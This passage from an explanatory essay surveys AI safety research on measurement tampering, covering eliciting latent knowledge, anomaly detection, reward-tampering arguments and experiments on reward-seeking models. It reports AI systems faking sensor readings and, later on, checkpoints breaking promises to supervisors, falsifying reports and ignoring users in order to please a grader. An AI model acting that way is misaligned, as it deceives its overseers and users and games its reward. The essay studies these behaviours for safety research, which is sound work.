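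This helps explain why people rarely have ontological crises about ordinary things. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a few examples, which suggests that babies have already picked out most of the things the words might refer to. They also cite evidence that separately trained neural networks develop similar internal representations.

The theorem may also explain what is wrong with small domes. On a calm day, the air beside the barometer and the air half a kilometre away give nearly the same estimate of the pressure, so many patches of air carry the same information. An agent that pressurises one dome changes only one patch. If its goal referred to the pressure that any patch in the region would reveal, pressurising one dome would not achieve it, even without a list of forbidden actions. The agent would have to change every patch, as it does when it fills the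 sky with carbon dioxide.

But the dome also breaks the redundancy condition on which the guarantee depends, because the air inside no longer reveals the pressure outside. The theorem therefore doesn't determine which of the two patches still counts as "pressure". It applies to one probability distribution over the observables, and the agent's actions can change that distribution. Ordinary weather would seldom produce a difference of 100 hectopascals between places so close together, but an agent searching for ways to obtain high pressure has a reason to look for such situations.

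The result also depends on the choice of X₁ and X₂. Two patches of air outside the dome share one natural latent, the pressure of the open atmosphere, while two patches inside share another, the pressure in the dome. Both translate reliably into other models, so the theorem can't determine which one the agent should care about. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate would still have to work out which words refer to natural latents over which parts of the world.

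The theorem guarantees that Alice's variable is a function of Bob's, but not that anybody knows the function, so a counterpart can exist without anybody being able to find it. For example, a finer model might contain everything needed to calculate atmospheric pressure, but in a form that the agent's designers can't read.

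## The view that tampering shows in how a reading is explained

Designers who can't read a model may still be able to tell when it reaches a familiar prediction in an unfamiliar way. A barometer reading is usually high because the air overhead is heavy, but under a pressurised dome it is high because a pump has packed air around the instrument. Some researchers propose using this difference as the boundary, so that a reading is sound if it comes about for the usual reason and tampered with otherwise. The designers supply trusted examples to determine what is usual, so they don't have to list forbidden actions or write down a goal.

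### The diamond in the vault

The view grew out of a problem posed by the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its main component predicts future camera footage from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and the AI searches for actions that score well. Some action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, leaving footage that looks just as good as if the diamond were safe.

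The predictor must represent the tampering somewhere, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of extracting this information *eliciting latent knowledge*. An obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a component that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. The designers train it on simple situations, where people can tell what happened, and hope its answers stay correct in complicated ones.

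Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's model of the situation into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the direct translator finds the points where the diamond is and checks whether they are inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions. If the diamond is gone but a false image would convince a person that it is safe, the direct translator answers that it is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

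The people in the training examples are never fooled, so the direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers there and fit the training data equally well. If people do make a few mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces them.

### The usual reason

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a 2022 post by Paul Christiano, suggests an approach that avoids the reporter. It starts from a set of cases in which the diamond appears safe on camera only because it is safe. The predictions in these cases follow a very specific pattern, since several cameras show the diamond from different angles and it barely changes between frames. The approach is to explain how the predictor's weights, the numbers it learned in training, produce that pattern, and then to check whether the same explanation applies in each new case.

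Suppose the explanation for why a diamond keeps appearing on camera is that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. If a robber replaces the diamond with a fake between two frames, the image stays the same only because the robber copied the diamond's appearance. If the robber feeds the cameras a false picture, they no longer pick up light from the diamond. Christiano thinks the explanation fails even for a perfect atom-for-atom replica. Atoms normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here a huge disturbance happened to end in the same arrangement. He suggests that if the diamond did keep appearing on camera for the normal reason, we could define whatever the robber did as not stealing it.

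Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, even if they look ordinary, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are themselves unusual. Let *f*(*x*) be a feature of the model's output on input *x*, such as whether it predicts that the diamond will appear safe, and let E[*f*] be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input *x**, the aim is to determine how much of the difference *f*(*x**) − E[*f*] comes from the factors that make *f* vary among the trusted cases, and how much comes from something new.

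One of Christiano's test problems shows how this could work in a world without labelled instruments. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die by a fixed rule, and a glider is a small pattern that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. One sensor detects whether the cell at (25, 25) is alive, and another does the same at (75, 75). In the trusted cases, whenever the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first does, a single glider has passed from one to the other. In a new case, separate gliders hit the two sensors 200 steps apart.

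Both sensors report their own cells correctly in the new case, so a search for altered sensors would find nothing. But anyone who took the two readings as a sign of one travelling glider would be wrong. The explanation criterion gives the right result here because it concerns why the readings occur together.

The plan depends on a notion of explanation that ARC did not have in 2022. ARC was looking for something weaker than proof, a form of heuristic argument that further information could overturn. Proof is too strict because nobody expects to prove that a detailed physical simulation keeps diamonds where they are. Christiano also warned that finding the explanations might be impossible even after ARC or someone else had defined them.

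### A benchmark from 2023

Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the first experiments on these ideas. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as an AI doing something bad while purposefully interfering with several measurements at once, so that the result looks good. The measurements must be robust enough that they wouldn't all fail together by chance. As with Everitt's input tampering, such interference can also count as gaming, in this case when the designers' written rule rewards only the appearance of a good result.

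In all four of their datasets, each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer. The measurements always match the truth in the trusted examples but may not in the untrusted ones, where the detection methods can't use the true answers. Among examples whose measurements are all positive, a detector has to distinguish *real positives*, where the outcome occurred, from *fake positives*, where it didn't.

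| Dataset | Text | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Python code in which a protector and a robber act on a vault | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and whether its printed contents include "Diamond" | Code built from 29 simple templates that never give a fake positive; untrusted code also draws on 76 harder ones |
| Stories | An AI's plan for making a set profit, written by GPT-4 | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transactions | Simply written stories from a narrower set of prompts |
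| Text properties | A passage, with changes to make if certain conditions hold | Whether the changed passage has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Instructions without the changes that imitate these three effects |
| Function correctness | A program and its tests | Whether the program passes each test | Programs of up to four lines, without any incorrect ones that pass a test |

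In one fake positive from the diamond dataset, the robber takes the diamond and an equally hard rock stays behind. The protector has rewritten the vault's code so that it always reports a diamond's shine and lists a diamond among the contents. The hardness, shine and contents measurements are all positive, each for a different reason, even though the diamond is gone.

The fake positives in the last dataset, by contrast, come from weak tests that nobody has tampered with. One program should add two numbers but instead doubles the first, and it passes because the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

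In half the examples the team generated for the diamond dataset, the diamond was safe and all the measurements were positive, but at least one measurement would have been positive even without the diamond. These examples are hard to classify because a detector of missing diamonds should pass them, while a detector of tampering should flag them. Roger and colleagues kept them for training but left them out of the final test, so the scores don't show how detectors handle a compromised sensor when the outcome is good.

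All the main methods begin with a language model that has learned to predict the measurements. Three of them add a *probe*, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activations:

- *Probing for evidence of tampering* trains the probe to recognise examples whose measurements contradict each other, in the hope that successful tampering resembles botched tampering.
- *Dirtiness probing* trains it to separate trusted positives from untrusted ones, in the hope that fakes look less like the trusted cases than real positives do.
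- *Probing after concept erasure* first removes the information about whether all the measurements are positive, then trains on trusted examples, in the hope that the probe will pick up the truth instead.

The fourth method, *exclusion fine-tuning*, retrains the model's overall verdict without the untrusted examples in which every measurement is positive, so the model does not learn to count the fakes as successes.

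The score is the probability that a detector ranks a random real positive above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the diamond dataset, probing for evidence of tampering scored 0.93 with a small code model, dirtiness probing 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. On the stories, probing for evidence of tampering did best but was far from perfect, and some simpler methods did worse than guessing. Probing for evidence of tampering also beat the simple baselines on text properties, but no method beat the simplest baseline on function correctness.

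The diamond scores support the view less than they seem to. According to the theory behind exclusion fine-tuning, both of its parts are needed, but one part alone scored 0.90. The scores also stayed about the same when the team replaced Python's keywords with arbitrary letters, so the models may have relied more on patterns in the data than on knowledge of how code works. A detector could score this well by learning what tampering tends to look like, without explaining the readings at all. The researchers also wrote the tampering themselves, so the experiments don't test an agent that has its own reasons to tamper.

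### Results since 2023

Later work has improved parts of the approach but has not produced a general detector. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, also from 2023, researchers at EleutherAI trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes on the middle layers usually recovered the right answer even when the model's output was wrong, so the models often still contained the information that a direct translator needs.

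Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, then used models of this kind to test anomaly detection. They tried many internal features and scoring rules for flagging cases that differed substantially from the training cases. Some detectors did very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may be good enough where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

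A different approach starts from the fact that several concepts can fit the trusted examples equally well. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) train a group of classifiers that all match the trusted labels. They then find the new, unlabelled cases on which the classifiers disagree most, and train the classifiers to disagree more confidently on those cases. Someone can then choose between the classifiers by labelling a few of the cases. On the 2023 benchmark, the method was competitive with earlier ones even though it didn't use the untrusted measurements.

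This method suits the agent with two concepts of pressure, column weight and impact force, which agree in every record from still, open air. If the method worked, it would learn both concepts and pick out the heated dome as a case to ask the designer about. It relies on an assumption about how often the concepts disagree in the new data, and it performed poorly when they disagreed less often than Daniels and colleagues had assumed. It also works best if human concepts form natural clusters in the model, an idea closely related to Wentworth's work on natural latents.

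Two projects monitor models while they are writing. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) fine-tunes a language model separately on ordinary instructions and on examples of reward hacking. It records the model's activations word by word and trains a classifier to estimate whether an output is a hack. *hacktrace* (2026) addresses the same problem in code generation. Someone must already have recognised hacking before a classifier can be trained on examples of it, and the appeal to a usual reason was meant to avoid that requirement. The first project's monitor could also succeed without separating tampering from gaming, because its category is reward hacking in general.

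### A success by a new route

Suppose a thief carries the diamond as far as the door, where the AI catches him with a robot arm it has never used before and puts the diamond back exactly where it was. The diamond is safe and the footage is accurate, but the usual explanation fails. The atoms are in their old arrangement because a large disturbance happened to end there. Christiano ruled out the perfect replica on the same ground, so an explanation strict enough to flag the replica also flags the rescue. A looser explanation, which requires only that the stone on the pedestal be the one that was there before, would flag the replica but not the rescue, though somebody would have to decide that this explanation is the right one.

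Cases like this may be common. Vaniver, commenting on the Alignment Forum copy of Christiano's post, thinks that in the typical important case we will want an AI to act for unusual reasons. The stories dataset has a version of the problem, since some of its AIs really do make their profit, but by hacking or forgery, which sounds like tampering.

False alarms may be tolerable in training. Roger and colleagues point out that if a detector gives a low reward to correct code that looks wrong, the AI learns to write code that is correct and looks correct. False alarms do more harm when the designers want the AI to find strategies that people wouldn't think of, because a detector of unusual reasons is most likely to flag those strategies.

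Roger and colleagues suggest another mark of tampering, which doesn't depend on familiarity. Half-finished tampering tends to leave contradictory readings, as when an AI has hacked one of two cameras and only the other shows an empty vault. When honest work is left half-finished, both cameras tend to show the empty vault. So an action that could easily have led to contradictory readings was probably an attempt to tamper. The robot arm would pass this test, because if it had missed the thief, every camera would have shown that the diamond was gone.

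The test can miss tampering, and it can also flag an AI that hasn't tampered. It would miss a half-inflated dome over all of a station's barometers, because the dome leaves no contradiction between their readings. An AI that defends the cameras against a thief trying to hack them would be flagged, because a half-finished defence leaves one camera hacked and the other working. Roger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet distinguish this AI from one that hacks the cameras itself.

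### Tampering among the trusted examples

The opposite failure occurs when the trusted examples already contain tampering. Suppose a detector had learned what normally produces a clean-air reading from data collected at the monitoring station in Xinyu while officials were running the mist cannons. Mist around the station would be part of the usual reason for a good reading. Another day of spraying would therefore look normal, and a day when the whole city's air was clean might set off the alarm.

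Even a few tampered examples among the trusted ones can also cause problems. If the explanation has to cover every trusted example, a single tampered one forces it to cover tampering. If it only has to cover most of them, it may also leave out rare causes that don't involve tampering, such as a severe storm, and the detector will flag those.

The designers therefore have to recognise tampering to keep it out of the trusted set. Roger and colleagues could do this because they wrote the simple templates themselves and knew which of the short programs were incorrect, so they could delete any incorrect ones that passed a test. Christiano and colleagues similarly propose to train the reporter where a weak AI runs the vault, so that any tampering is obvious to the people watching. The method can extend the boundary from easy cases to hard ones, but the designers must already be able to draw it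 in the easy cases.

### Whose usual reason?

Once someone has fixed a model, a set of reference cases and a standard of explanation, whether the explanation covers a new case would be a matter of fact. But people with different purposes will choose different reference cases. The forecaster trusts records from the open air, while the technician trusts records from the calibration chamber. If an agent raises a reading with a pump, that reading is anomalous compared with the forecaster's records but normal compared with the technician's.

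Even with one set of records, there is a choice about how far back the explanation should go. In the forecaster's records, the readings were high because the air overhead was heavy, and the air was heavy because the weather had moved it there. When an agent fills the sky with carbon dioxide, the readings are still high because the air is heavy, but the weather didn't make it heavy. The reading is sound if the explanation stops at the weight of the air, which agrees with Armstrong's verdict, but it is an anomaly if the explanation goes back one step further to the weather.

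So the reference cases serve much the same purpose as the goal G in Armstrong's definition. They are more practical, since designers can often pick out good examples of something they couldn't define. But examples settle only the questions on which they differ.

In a December 2023 post, *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, Roger's group wrote that they had not found a precise definition of measurement tampering that would show whether a given dataset had the right structure. They still thought detecting tampering was easier than supervising a stronger AI in general, because the measurements would be sufficient if nobody tampered with them. A reader of the benchmark's announcement on LessWrong doubted that anyone could construct such measurements for most of the important tasks, and could not see how measurement tampering differed from ordinary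 specification gaming.

Commenters on the December post discussed whether people could recognise tampering at all. One said that some tampering is continuous with good behaviour, since an AI rewarded through users' ratings can move gradually from pleasing users to manipulating them. Overwriting the reward, by contrast, is a clear break from good behaviour. Another commenter agreed that there is usually no sharp boundary, but thought this mattered little in modest settings that people can oversee effectively.

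A defender of the method described a scheme in which human raters read a full report of what the AI did and its consequences. The AI could then tamper with the report, the information that goes into it, or the rater's feelings about it. The defender hoped that such actions would be clearly distinct inside the model even if an outsider couldn't tell them apart, and expected a large enough set of measurements to prevent catastrophic mistakes in borderline cases. Whether this hope holds is an empirical question, and the mixed results from Johnston and colleagues give it only limited support.

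Another commenter argued that the distinction is a "value judgement". An AI can raise a weak supervisor's scores by making things better in ways the supervisor can detect, or by making the supervisor more likely to err in its favour, and telling these apart requires knowing what people would count as better. The commenter expected language models to make this judgement moderately well and to check it with people. The reply was that a powerful model would probably know when it was tampering and asking it might work, but that people might be unable to check its answer. If an AI designed useful proteins and no biologist understood why they worked, it isn't clear what a person could confirm.

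## Whether reward can teach an agent the difference between a signal and what it stands for

If people can't always check a reading against the world, an agent that could tell the reading from its target and worked for the target would help. Designers tell a reinforcement learner what they want mainly through rewards, so it would have to learn the difference from those rewards. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that it can't. An agent that gets a large reward when the world is satisfactory may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied people, and "no observation can refute that".

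### The box and the camera

"Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward" assumes in its main example that the problem of writing a good reward function is solved. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number in the camera's image, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody gives the agent a model of the world, so it has to learn from experience how its actions affect the number.

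In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen describes two models the agent could form. In the *distal* model (far from the agent's own computation), reward equals the number on the box. In the *proximal* model (close to that computation), reward equals the number the camera records. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the two numbers have always matched, so both models fit every past reward. An agent that began by thinking the distal model three times as likely as the proximal one would still think so after a million such rewards.

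To tell the models apart, the agent needs a situation in which they predict different rewards. It could hold a sheet of paper with the number 1 on it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.4. The distal model then predicts a reward of 0.4, and the proximal model predicts 1. The program reads the number in the camera image, so the agent receives 1, which refutes the distal model.

The test could not have refuted the proximal model. That would require the agent to receive a reward that differed from the number in front of the camera, and the equipment, as built, sets the reward to that number. If somebody put a false signal on the camera's wire, the two would differ, but the agent would only gain evidence for a model even closer to its own computation, in which reward equals the number on the wire. Experiments of this kind can only move the agent's explanation inwards along the channel.

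How far inwards the agent can trace its reward depends on which links it can break. Suppose the pressure agent can build a dome but can't reach the barometer or its wire. It can learn that its reward doesn't follow the open atmosphere, but not whether the reward follows the air in the dome or the reading. An agent that could only change the weather would never be able to tell any of the links apart. One of the podcast's hosts asked Cohen where the reward really comes from in the box example. He answered that if the agent never interrupts the channel, we should call both models equally correct.

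### What the argument assumes

The argument so far needs four assumptions. The paper has two more, about whether a powerful agent could seize control of its reward, but they don't affect what the agent can learn.

The agent must first be at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen imagines an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, fifty times each. To do well, it has to guess what earns reward in each game, test its guesses, and use the answer in the remaining rounds. It must also plan rationally when it is uncertain, which includes seeking information when it is worth what the agent gives up to get it. It must not start out far more confident in the distal model than in the proximal one. Cohen and Hutter, in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, describe such an agent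 as having no "strong innate convictions" about minor details of the world. Finally, the agent must have to give up little to run experiments.

A small calculation shows how these assumptions interact. Let *q* be the probability that the agent assigns to the proximal model, and suppose that honest work earns an average reward of *r* per step. The test costs *c* in lost reward. If the proximal model is right, the agent can afterwards show the camera a 1 for each of its *N* remaining steps, assuming nobody stops it. Testing is then worthwhile if

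*qN*(1 − *r*) > *c*.

With *r* at 0.5 and *c* at 1, an agent with a thousand steps left should run the test if it assigns the proximal model a probability above 0.2 percent. With five steps left, it should run the test only if that probability is above 40 percent.

Cohen accepts that each assumption can fail, and he has designed an agent that doesn't plan in the required way. His example of an agent with a strong initial preference for the distal model is a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is a very simple hypothesis, while the alternative involves a planet, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and some way to interfere with the computer by moving pawns. A rational chess program would spend no time on that alternative. The preference is much harder to justify for an agent whose work already requires it to understand cameras and computers, because the proximal model then adds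 little complexity.

One of the hosts asked whether the designers could hold up the sheet of paper themselves during training and tell the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would have to tell it through another signal, such as a button they press when a reward is wrong. The agent could then adopt the model "reward is what the camera sees, unless somebody has pressed the button". This proximal model fits the corrected data as well as the distal model does, though it is slightly more complicated. Enough corrections might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it, and Cohen would like people to investigate this. But the agent would still be relying on its preference for simple hypotheses, because the rewards fit both models.

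The proximal model is true, because reward does equal what the camera sees, so the agent isn't making a mistake. The designers wanted it to learn what the number was supposed to indicate, which is different from what causes the number. A nurse who sees a patient warm a thermometer against a lamp learns that the lamp can raise the reading. She doesn't conclude that her job was to produce high or low readings all along, because she already knew what thermometers are for. An agent that treated its reward as a report about something else could reason the same way, but it would need to have that attitude before the rewards arrived.

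### The distality problem

Cohen takes the words "distal" and "proximal" from a problem in the philosophy of mind. When someone sees a tree, light travels from the tree to the eye and sets off activity in the retina and the optic nerve. The resulting mental state depends on every link in this chain. Philosophers ask what makes the state about the tree rather than the light, the retina or the nerve.

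Fred Dretske tried to answer this with a theory of information. On his account, a state carries the information that something is the case if that thing is certain given the state and normal background conditions. This doesn't single out the tree, since a reliable visual state also carries information about the retina. Dretske responded by pointing to creatures that can detect the same object in more than one way. An animal might recognise a poisonous plant sometimes by the shape of its leaf and sometimes by its smell, and go into the same internal state either way. That state guarantees that the plant is there, but not that there is any particular pattern at the eye or chemical at the nose.

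The objection is that the state also guarantees something close to the body, namely "this pattern at the eye or that chemical at the nose". Dretske replied that an animal that can learn can keep adding cues, so no fixed list of cues stays matched to the state throughout the animal's life. Critics answer that there is still a complete list at any given moment.

If the designers reward the pressure agent only when at least two of three barometers read high, no single barometer determines the reward. But the hypothesis "reward follows any two of the three readings" still fits the data as well as "reward follows the atmosphere". Like Cohen's button, the extra barometers make the rival hypothesis longer but don't refute it.

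According to *teleosemantics*, a family of theories that define meaning by history, a state is about whatever natural selection or learning preserved it for indicating. The main attraction of these theories is that they allow for error without an interpreter, because a state can fail to do what earlier states of its kind were preserved for doing.

Dretske himself described a difficult case for this answer in a 1986 essay. Some bacteria in the northern hemisphere contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and steer them down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water, which is poisonous to them. A bar magnet held nearby can steer them up into that water and kill them. The bacterium's magnet could then be said to misrepresent where the safe water is, or to represent the direction of the local magnetic field correctly. In the bacteria's natural surroundings, the field pointed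 towards safe water, so selection favoured an organ that tracked both.

Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of teleosemantics, replies that what the organ indicates depends on what the bacterium needs. Safe water kept its ancestors alive, and the magnetic field helped them only by leading them to it. On this view, the organ indicates safe water, and the bar magnet causes an error.

This reply works well for bacteria but gives an awkward result for reinforcement learners. Reward determines which of the agent's tendencies survive training, much as safe water determines which tendencies survive in the bacteria's evolution. If the agent shows the camera a sheet of paper, the resulting reward strengthens whatever led to it, even though the number on the box hasn't changed. By Millikan's standard, the agent's states would seem to be about the camera's number, or something even closer to the reward.

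But designers also select agents, by discarding those they find unsatisfactory. If they would have scrapped an agent whose rewards rose while the world got worse, they kept this agent for its effects on the world. The two selection histories support different answers about what the agent's states are for, and teleosemantics doesn't obviously favour either. Neither history gives the agent a reason to care which answer is correct.

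### Reference in language models

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) applies theories of this kind to language models. It starts from a problem that Stevan Harnad posed in 1990 about a system that has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. The system can look up each string of symbols and find more strings, but nothing seems to connect any of them to the things they name. Language models compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of symbols, and the same problem arises for the vectors.

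Coelho Mollo and Millière find that researchers use the word "grounding" for at least five things: reference to the world, connection to the senses and movement, relations between words, shared understanding between speakers, and access to knowledge. They argue that the grounding problem is about reference. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) sets out their view that an internal state refers to something if it stands in the right causal and informational relation to that thing, and if a history of selection has given it the function of carrying that information.

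Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that some language models can meet these conditions, particularly those tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of answers determine the reward. They add that a model needs neither a body nor images to do so. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow for reference without RLHF in limited domains. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* attributes another route to the philosopher Koch, in which a model's words inherit their reference from the people who wrote its training text, much as we can talk about Aristotle because others passed his name down to us.

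If any of this is right, a language model can have states that are about the atmosphere and not merely about the phrase "the atmosphere". That removes one possible obstacle to learning the boundary, but it doesn't solve Cohen's problem. His agent must already be able to represent both the box and the camera to form the two models, but it still has to determine whether to optimize for the box or the camera.

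RLHF also brings back the human simulator problem, in which a reporter answers with what a person would conclude. Raters reward answers that *seem* true to them, so a history of ratings can't give a model's states the function of tracking truth rather than its appearance.

### Dispositions instead of hypotheses

The discussion so far assumes that the agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Alex Turner rejects that assumption in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, which concerns policy-gradient training. In this kind of training, an algorithm adjusts a network's parameters to make the actions that preceded high reward more likely. Turner argues that reward changes the network, but the network need not contain any hypothesis about reward or any desire for it.

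Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it would reliably choose getting the reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting the reward. If the task is to eat pizza, it would skip the pizza and take the reward. He denies that training will usually produce such agents. A pressure agent that earned all its rewards by releasing gas in open country may only have acquired a tendency to release gas. It never put paper in front of a camera, because its training didn't strengthen a habit of working out what the reward was for.

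Cohen answers on Hear This Idea that this may be true of narrow tasks but not of an agent that has to learn new goals as it works. An agent playing one unfamiliar game after another must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be doing. It can interfere with that observation, whether or not anyone calls it reward. He also thinks part of the disagreement is about wording. He would say that a chess program is convinced reward comes only from winning, while others would say that it just wants to win.

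Turner raised the objection again in the comments under Demski's 2017 post on the easy and hard problems of wireheading. Demski agreed that nothing in the definition of a reinforcement learner makes it seek control of its reward. But he worried that no feedback can count against a model that does seek control. Suppose one model correctly represents the process that produces the reward, and another represents what the designers had in mind. If the two are equally competent, the first will always predict the rewards at least as well as the second.

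Turner replied that networks don't acquire motives according to how well those motives predict reward, and that the order of events matters. An agent might come to value diamonds before it knows anything about its training. By the time it found out, it might already be earning so much reward by acting on its values that training would change little. Demski doubted this, with low confidence, because his understanding of how large networks learn suggested that the order of the evidence makes little difference. He thought this might be truer of language models than of reinforcement learning. Turner thought the argument proved too much, since an agent that valued diamonds could learn about its training and then set its own learning rate to zero, so that no reward could change it.

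Demski's point still holds if we restate it in Turner's terms. A tendency to do what the designers want and a tendency to do what will score well lead to the same actions as long as the scoring is accurate. When the scoring is wrong, the second tendency earns more reward, so reward never favours the first over the second. But Demski's argument doesn't show that training will produce the second tendency, and Turner's claim is about what training produces. Both could be right, in which case the outcome would depend on what the network is like before the rewards begin.

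Language models are a special case here, as Turner has since accepted. Their training text covers rewards, graders and reinforcement learning, so training can strengthen the idea of pursuing reward from the start. The text also contains a great deal about what people want.

### What trained models follow

One way to find out is to look inside a network. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a small set of neurons whose activity encodes reward prediction error, meaning a sudden change in how much reward to expect. The researchers divided a model's answer into paragraphs and, at each break, had the model finish the answer many times to estimate its chance of ending up correct. They then trained a probe to predict, from the model's internal state, how much each paragraph had raised or lowered that chance. In this set-up, the rewarded answers are exactly the correct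 ones, so the neurons' activity could reflect either correctness or reward, which is the same ambiguity Cohen describes.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites stronger evidence from Anthropic that some models represent the *grader*, the automated process that scores their work. In about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. When researchers weakened Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader during training tasks, the model's behaviour changed and its reward fell, so it had been using the representation.

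Højmark's team, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether models favour what a grader rewards when another party wants something different. They fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts describing both preferences, because models often recognise a prompt that states the grader's preference as a test and answer accordingly. One copy of a model might learn that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the shares of programs with comprehensions from the first and second copies, then *R*₁ − *R*₂ measures how strongly the model favours the grader's preference over the users'.

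The two parties' preferences must conflict. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models tended to assume that everyone else shared it, so a model that switched to comprehensions might have been trying to please the users.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure correctly identified whom each version was trained to please every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

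They then tested four checkpoints (saved stages) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's preference for the grader over the users, the leadership or an invented European law grew during the run. Preferences between those other parties changed much less. The preference for the grader grew clearly on two of the four main sets of tasks, and the results were mixed on the other two.

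The most striking results come from a test of honesty in which the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the job without it. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the job while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the opposite.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
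|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. Models that had learned to exploit faulty rewards also followed the grader more. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to exploit rewards shifted by 86. For another open model, Kimi K2.5, the shifts were only 2 and 15 points.

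These experiments run from outside the model the kind of test that Cohen's agent runs with its sheet of paper. The documents set the grader against the leadership, though the two had always agreed in training, and the model's behaviour shows which one it follows. The late o3 checkpoint mostly followed the grader, which is evidence against the hope that reward will teach a model its designers' intentions by default, at least without safety training. Højmark and colleagues also restate Demski's point as a practical difficulty, which is that a model that correctly anticipates the grader earns high reward, so training cannot penalise its motive.

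The results damage Turner's position less than they may seem to. The late checkpoint broke its promise to finish the job, whereas Turner's reward optimizer would give up the job for the reward. One of the team's hand-picked transcripts comes closer to that behavior. A user asks for an odd number, data in the prompt shows that the grader rewards even ones, and a late checkpoint decides to ignore the user.

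Even there, the model follows the grader's *standards*, which are only one part of the channel. The later parts are the program that applies the standards, the score it writes and the memory that holds the score. A model could try hard to meet the grader's standards and still have no tendency to overwrite the score. To test this, an experimenter would need documents in which the standards and the score diverge, such as a description of a grader whose standards favor one kind of program but which, because of a bug, records a higher score for another.

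## Whether human judges are instruments or part of the world being judged

Højmark and colleagues could set the grader's preference against the users' because the grader and the users were different parties. Often the users are also the graders. A user's rating of an AI system is a measurement, the user's satisfaction may be the target, and one action can change both.

Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that gets its feedback from a survey and increases the magnification of the user's screen. The magnification mostly affects the user's surroundings by making text easier to read, but it may also make parts of the survey harder to notice.

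Suppose the survey asks for scores from 1 to 5 on four subjects. Before the change, the user would have given 2 for readability, 4 for speed, 4 for accuracy and 1 for privacy, an average of 2.75. The larger text raises her readability score to 5 but pushes the privacy question off the screen, so her average is now 4.33. If she had seen every question, it would have been 3.5. Of the 1.58-point rise, 0.75 is a real improvement and 0.83 comes from the hidden question.

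The action is part improvement and part tampering, and we can separate the two effects because we know how she would have answered the missing question. Separating them is harder when the assistant changes the user instead of her screen. In another of Kumar's examples, the assistant makes its user dependent on addictive games. She sees the whole survey and answers it honestly, and her ratings go up because her preferences have become easier to predict and satisfy.

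### Preferences before manipulation

In their formal version of the example, Kumar and colleagues fix the true reward in advance as the user's satisfaction according to her "idealized preferences prior to any manipulation". Any difference between those preferences and the ones she reports counts as corruption of the feedback, whether it comes from her state of mind or from biased information. If she wouldn't originally have endorsed the games, her later enthusiasm for them therefore counts as a fault in the instrument.

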